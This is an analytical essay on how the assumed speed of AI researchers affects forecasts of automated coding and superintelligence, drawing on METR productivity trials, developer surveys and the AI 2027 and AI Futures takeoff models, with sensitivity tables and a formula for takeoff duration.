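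The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Assuming that AI systems did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the median expert put the chance at 20.5% and the median superforecaster at 18%. The experts considered the acceleration more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

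These probabilities look low beside the interviews, perhaps partly because the interviewees assumed full automation, while the forecasters also had to judge whether it would come in time. Four of the five researchers interviewed gave at least one answer of 3x or more, and the fifth gave 3x for 30 years of progress. The forecasters' definition is also demanding. If chips provide half of normal progress and don't speed up, tripling the total requires software to improve five times as fast for the whole two years, which is the multiplier Kokotajlo and Lifland give the superhuman coder. A year at the normal pace followed by a year at five times that pace would also count, but software would then have to improve nine times as fast in the second year.

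METR describes the results as only suggestive. The sample was small, only one of the experts had a doctorate in computer science, and some participants seem to have understood the question differently from the organisers. Even if acceleration by 2029 is unlikely, a large speedup could still happen a few years later.

### What trials have measured

In a 2024 trial at Google, 96 engineers did a complex task, some with three AI features and some without. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimates that AI cut the time by about 21%, which makes the engineers 1.27 times as fast, although the confidence interval is wide.

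In early 2025, a METR trial found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes the trial, in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers had expected AI to shorten their work by 24%.

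A new trial that began in August 2025 gave a less clear result. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the original trial, and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks these figures probably understate the gain, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

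Developers' own estimates of the gains are larger. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers. The median respondent reported doing tasks 3 times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. The two figures can differ because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may add little to the project.

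In one question about value, METR asked respondents how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. METR expected these answers to be higher than those about time, because a group loses some effort to coordination, but they weren't clearly higher. The answers are weak evidence about the parallelization penalty, since replacing one person with two is very different from adding 30 copies of everyone.

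The value figures may also be too high. METR's own staff, who know that developers in the early-2025 trial overestimated AI's help by about 40 percentage points, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains.

Anthropic has surveyed its staff about their productivity with new models. METR notes that the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and that the one for Claude Mythos was a Slack poll of 130 people. In April 2026, the geometric mean of the staff's answers was about 4x. METR suspects that such surveys overestimate the gain because employees estimate how much longer their current tasks would take without AI, including tasks they would never have done without it. It recommends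 asking about value instead, and asking managers rather than individual staff.

### From assisted work to full automation

Even a perfect measurement of these gains would be weak evidence about AI that works 30 times as fast as a person and needs no help. As long as people do part of a task, the time they take limits the overall speedup (Amdahl's law). Suppose AI does six hours of an eight-hour task at 30 times human speed, and a person does the other two hours. The task then takes two hours and 12 minutes, a speedup of 3.6 times. Doubling the AI's speed raises this only to 3.8. If the AI could also do the person's two hours, the task would take 16 minutes at the original speed and eight at the doubled speed.

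A trial of assisted work can therefore yield a small speedup even when the AI is very fast, and it can't measure how much a faster AI would achieve alone. The speedup could rise from under 4 times to 30 times when AI takes over the last quarter of the work. But AI may do that quarter worst, and if it does it slowly or badly, the speedup from full automation will be much smaller.

The trials also timed ordinary software tasks, usually a couple of hours long, in projects where nobody was waiting for a cluster of chips. They therefore don't show how much a shortage of experiment compute would limit faster researchers. No trial so far has varied an AI researcher's speed while holding its skill and chip supply constant.

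## How far forecast dates move when the speed figure changes

A higher speed figure can move two dates in a forecast. It delays a milestone that requires speed, because companies need longer to build an AI that fast. Once AI does the research, it also brings superintelligence closer. In AI 2027's forecasts, changing the speed from 30 times a human's to 10 or 100 times moves either date by a few months. Some other inputs that are at least as uncertain move the dates by years.

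### When the milestone requires speed

Lifland and Jurkovic start from an AI that matches the best humans on RE-Bench. They estimate how much progress separates it from a superhuman coder, one missing ability at a time. The table gives their median estimates and those of the FutureSearch forecasters, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The sums are approximate because medians don't add exactly.

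| What the AI still lacks | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to do much longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handling several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
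| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Cost and speed make up about a sixth of the total for all three.

The cost-and-speed step takes less calendar time than the table shows, because an AI that is nearly a superhuman coder already helps with research. If half of normal progress comes from software and half from chips, and the AI triples the speed of software progress only, overall progress doubles. Lifland's estimate then falls from 6.9 months to about 3.5, and FutureSearch's falls from 13.5 to just under 7.

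Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch attributes the longer estimate to a different view of prices. Lifland started from Epoch AI's 50-fold annual fall, while Schwarz expects the cost of tokens to fall closer to tenfold a year. A 30-fold drop takes ten months at the first rate and 18 at the second. FutureSearch's median lies between the two, so it implies that prices fall faster than tenfold a year, unless the AI has a head start. It may well have one, because AI systems were already cheaper and faster than people on METR's tasks. Lifland cuts this step to four months for that reason in a simpler version of the forecast.

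Schwarz also writes that the other forecasters expected the number of tokens per task to fall 1,000-fold a year. Lifland calculated that rate by comparing two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but he gave that comparison less weight.

The disagreement about cost and speed is the smallest of the four that Schwarz discusses, accounting for 7 of the 39 months by which FutureSearch's estimates exceed the others'. The largest accounts for 14 months and concerns work without ready-made feedback. Schwarz argues that if a task takes a person six months, building an AI to do it can hardly take much less, because researchers need about that long to produce training examples or check the AI's results. This delay is also serial, but it comes before a fast AI exists to shorten it.

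In December 2025, Lifland corrected his estimate, which he had based on speed and cost. He now thinks he should have used speed and the number of copies. The corrected method expresses both requirements as an increase in parallel labour. He counts a 30-fold speedup as equivalent to 30², or 900, times as many workers. Having 30 times as many agents as well brings the total increase to 27,000-fold.

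He then asks how quickly AI companies have been increasing this quantity. On RE-Bench, the newer of the two models needed a tenth of the tokens, so it was ten times as fast. This counts as a 100-fold increase in labour in four months. In Epoch's price data, tokens became 30 times cheaper and models twice as fast over nine months. A copy that runs twice as fast also generates twice as many tokens, so the same budget pays for only 15 times as many copies. The increase is therefore 15 × 2², or 60-fold. The first trend reaches 27,000 in about nine months and the second in about 22. FutureSearch's 13.5 months falls between them, so the correction removes much of the original disagreement.

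Lifland's method also works for other speed requirements. He published results only for 30x, and the other rows repeat his calculation with different speeds.

| Required speed, with 30 times as many agents | Increase in labour needed | Months on the RE-Bench trend | Months on the Epoch trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 30 | 3 | 7 |
| 10x | 3,000 | 7 | 18 |
| 30x | 27,000 | 9 | 22 |
| 100x | 300,000 | 11 | 28 |

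Raising the required speed from 10x to 100x adds four months on one trend and ten on the other, again at the 2024 pace. The delay is this small because both trends are exponential, so on each trend every tenfold increase adds the same number of months.

By comparison, a bug in the code that simulated AI's growing help with research moved Lifland's median for the superhuman coder by about nine months. In one example, the code produced a multiplier of 3.06 halfway to the milestone instead of the correct 1.87. In Lifland's May 2025 revision, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research moved the medians of his two models back by 13 and 8 months. The whole revision moved them back by 18 and 15 months.

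### The weaker milestone

The AI Futures Project's main coding milestone is now the automated coder. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the project's new model, an automated coder must get as much coding done with 5% of a company's computing power as the whole coding staff would without AI. It doesn't have to be 30 times as fast as anyone, so a large number of slow copies could qualify.

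With Lifland's parameters, the model's median date is late 2030 for the automated coder and 2032 for the superhuman coder. The speed requirement explains only part of that gap, because a superhuman coder must also match the company's best programmer and be available in much larger numbers.

Readers who compare forecasts across years can underestimate how much the project's views have changed. With the same speed requirement for the superhuman coder, the old time-horizon model predicted January 2027 with its median parameters, and the new model predicts December 2031. About two of the five years come from expecting less help from AI before the milestone. Updated parameters, slower growth in chips and staff, and the inclusion of experiment compute add about a year each.

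If AI turns out slower than forecasters expected, the effect on the dates depends on how they defined the milestone. If the definition requires a 30x speed, the milestone comes later, but the AI that meets it is as fast as the takeoff forecast assumes. Without a speed requirement, the milestone date stays the same, but the progress multiplier has to be lower. A forecaster who both delays the milestone and lowers the multiplier counts the slowness twice.

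### How the takeoff calculation works

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide human-only time by the progress multiplier, which they let rise from its value at one milestone to its value at the next. They interpolate exponentially, so the multiplier grows by the same percentage with each equal share of the work. If it rises from 5 to 25, it is about 11 halfway through the work, whereas linear interpolation would give 15.

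If *u* is the share of the step already done, the multiplier at that point is *a* × (*b*/*a*)^*u*. Each small piece of the human-only time *H* then takes that much time divided by the current multiplier. Adding up all the pieces gives

calendar time = *H* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table compares the formula with the medians that Kokotajlo and Lifland got from their simulation. The superintelligent AI researcher in it is a system far better at research than any human.

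| Step | Human-only years | Multiplier | Years by the formula | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The first result is a little too high because it leaves out the simulation's 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher, in which case the step takes no time. Including that chance lowers the median to about 0.34 years, which rounds to the published figure.

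### The takeoff at other speeds

Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't publish results for other speeds, but the formula can be used to estimate them. Their figures imply that progress rises with speed to the power 0.57 (see the section on combining speed and copies). For a speed of *s*, the rough recalculation below, in months, scales the last three multipliers by (*s*/30)^0.57. It keeps the coder's multiplier at 5 because most of the coder's gain comes from cheap coding labour.

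| Speed | Multipliers | First step | Second step | Third step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 5, 13, 134, 1,069 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| 15x | 5, 17, 168, 1,347 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 13.7 |
| 30x | 5, 25, 250, 2,000 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 10.3 |
| 50x | 5, 33, 335, 2,676 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| 100x | 5, 50, 497, 3,973 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 6.5 |

Takeoff lasts about 1.4 years at 10 times human speed, 0.9 years at 30 times and 0.5 years at 100 times. Going from 30 to 50 times, the two speeds in AI 2027, shortens takeoff by about two months.

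These totals are less reliable than the comparison between them. The published medians for the three steps add up to about nine months, but Kokotajlo and Lifland's median date for superintelligence is 13 months after their median date for the superhuman coder. Each step has a small chance of taking very long, so the median of the total time is higher than the sum of the steps' medians.

The exponent is also weakly supported, because it comes from one estimate of what a 30-fold speedup would do for human researchers, and the table applies it to AI far beyond human ability. Holding the coder's multiplier at 5 matters less. If it changed with speed as the other multipliers do, takeoff would last 19 months at 10x and five months at 100x.

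Suppose AI runs at a third of the speed that AI 2027 assumes. If the forecaster drops the milestone's speed requirement, takeoff lasts about six months longer. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that AI stays at 10x speed throughout takeoff, when companies would be working to make it faster. If the forecaster keeps the requirement, the milestone comes two to five months later by Lifland's corrected method, or less if AI is already speeding up research. In either case, a threefold error in speed shifts the date of superintelligence by perhaps two to six months.

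### Inputs that matter more

Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the human-only time of the second step runs from 2.3 to 380 years. By the formula, the step takes about two weeks at one end and about six years at the other. (Their table prints the upper end of the calendar time as 56 years, but this looks like a misprint for 5.6, because they expect the milestone by 2034 at the same level of confidence.)

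The next table shows how long the whole takeoff lasts when one input changes at a time. The ranges are 90% intervals for the multipliers and 80% intervals for human-only time. The range for speed is only a set of example values.

| Input | Low value | Takeoff | High value | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder's multiplier | 3.4 | 12 months | 10 | 9 months |
| Speed | 10x | 16 months | 100x | 7 months |
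| Human-only time, first step | 1.5 years | 7 months | 10 years | 17 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher's multiplier, with later ones in proportion | 8 | 25 months | 139 | 4 months |
| Human-only time, second step | 2.3 years | 7 months | 380 years | 6.5 years |

The speed figure affects the forecast date about as much as the estimate of how long the first step would take humans without AI, and much less than the same estimate for the second step. The estimate for the third step is even more uncertain, with an 80% interval that extends to a million years for humans alone, or nearly 1,700 years with AI's help. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this upper end is probably too high, but note that improvement from software alone could slow dramatically before superintelligence.

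The range for the second step is so wide because it depends on an earlier guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that humans would need 10 years of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and another 5 to match its best. Total effort therefore grows 1.5-fold between those two levels, from 10 years to 15. The superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median, so they assume that reaching it takes two more 1.5-fold increases. That brings the total to about 34 years, or about 19 more than the first 15, for the second step.

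If matching the best researcher took 10 years instead of 5, total effort would have doubled between the two levels. Two more doublings would raise it from 20 years to 80, so the step would need 60 human-only years. The step would last about 11 months instead of under four. Changing this guess from 5 to 10 years thus adds more time to the step than reducing AI's speed from 100x to 10x.

FutureSearch's estimates show how much the multiplier matters. Its forecasters expect the second step to take humans only 11.5 years, but they estimate its calendar time at one year, more than three times Kokotajlo and Lifland's median. If the formula describes their view, their multipliers must be less than a fifth of Kokotajlo and Lifland's, rising from roughly 4.5 to 45. A lower speed alone would make the multipliers that small only if AI researchers worked about 1.5 times as fast as people. The FutureSearch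 forecasters must therefore disagree with Kokotajlo and Lifland about more than speed, probably about how much progress extra research labour can bring.

### When speed matters more, and when it hardly matters

The effect of speed depends on how much experiment compute limits research. The table repeats the takeoff calculation with different exponents. It holds fixed the multipliers that apply at 30 times human speed, so it shows only how much changing the speed from 30 matters.

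| Speed exponent | 10x | 30x | 100x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 months | 10 months | 9 months |
| 0.57 | 16 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 1 | 24 months | 10 months | 5 months |

With an exponent of 1, compute doesn't limit the gains from speed, and takeoff takes almost five times as long with AI at 10 times human speed as with AI at 100 times. This would be most accurate for theoretical work, or if AI learned to get most of its results from very small experiments. An exponent of 0.2 matches the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights and a *ρ* of −0.4, for researchers already about 30 times as fast as people. With that exponent, a tenfold difference in speed changes the length of takeoff by little more than three months.

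Training time can also limit how short each step gets, because a company that has found a better algorithm must train a model with it before the model can help with the next discovery. If training took two months per step, takeoff at 100 times human speed would last nearly eight months instead of six and a half. At 30 times human speed, the length of takeoff would hardly change, because only the last step is shorter than two months, and only slightly. Long training runs therefore remove much of the advantage of very fast AI.

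Speed also doesn't affect whether takeoff keeps accelerating. In AI 2027's takeoff model, each doubling of the multiplier takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the newer model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only research taste improves. A higher constant speed would shorten every doubling by the same percentage without changing these ratios. If the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them, faster researchers reach the slowdown sooner.

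### Published sensitivity analyses

No published analysis varies an AI researcher's serial speed on its own, because the main models don't include it as a separate input. The closest evidence comes from analyses that vary related inputs.

METR changed one parameter at a time in its simple timelines model and recorded the median year in which AI does 99% of AI research. Changing the strength of diminishing returns to software research or the pace at which AI takes over tasks delayed that year the most. The other parameters had modest effects.

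The AI Futures Model has many more parameters, which visitors to its website can change, and its developers put the five with the largest effects on the main page. The forecast date for the automated coder depends heavily on whether each doubling of AI's time horizon is easier than the last. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, switching from an accelerating trend to a steady exponential one delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. If time horizons double every four months, as they seemed to at the end of 2025, the forecast date is 2030 even with the steady trend.

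After that milestone, the growth of AI's research taste matters most. But a reader who went through the model with its developers found several other parameters that could extend the period from automated coder to superintelligence to more than six and a half years. Two of them are closely related to speed: how much research slows with a tenth of the experiment compute, and how fast it could go with unlimited coding labour.

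A later start can also lengthen takeoff. In the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a reader reports that making later time-horizon doublings harder lengthened takeoff from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the model's developers then used a different parameter to delay the automated coder by about as much, and takeoff was similarly long, at four years and two months. The developer thinks the main cause is that computing power grows more slowly in later years. In this model, a demanding speed requirement could therefore lengthen takeoff by delaying its start until computing power is growing more slowly.

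The choice of model affects forecast dates more than the choice of speed figure does. The new model gives a 38% chance that takeoff from the superhuman coder will be as fast as the AI 2027 median of about a year. It gives a 26% chance that superintelligence will follow the automated coder within a year, which Lifland raises to 30% for reasons outside the model.

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also starts from AI that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson and Houlden convert all later improvements into more parallel workers. A gain in speed would then count as extra workers, so it is hard to isolate the effect of speed in their model.

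### The forecast updates of 2026

Up to and including its April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project based its forecasts of when an automated coder would arrive mainly on METR's time horizons, which don't measure how fast an AI works. In August, it added two methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group trusts most, extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up software engineers' work at AI companies.

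This brings a kind of speed requirement back into the forecast, although it applies to engineers with AI help rather than to the AI itself. In the simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially until uplift is high enough for an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

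In the full model's median case, uplift at the milestone is 32. Using 32 in the simple version moves the milestone about three and a half months later. Changing the estimate of today's uplift moves the date much more. If today's uplift is already 4, the average in Anthropic's April survey, the milestone is 13 months away. If it is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the milestone is 44 months away at the same doubling time. Forecasters can narrow this range by measuring how much AI helps engineers now, without knowing how fast future AI will think.

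The August update made the model simulate the training of the leading AI system, so new algorithms no longer improve that system immediately. This change lengthens takeoff somewhat and makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The group also made its assumptions about research taste slightly more optimistic. Overall, its dates for the automated coder became slightly earlier. The update didn't add a separate speed variable.

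The project's members also worry about serial delays that their model leaves out. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to think more about serial speed bottlenecks, because the model assumes experiment compute will be the limit. In August, his colleague Brendan Halstead adjusted his own forecast for unknown delays of this kind. He assumes a 25% chance that they will make AI take at least six months to go from automated coder to matching top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.
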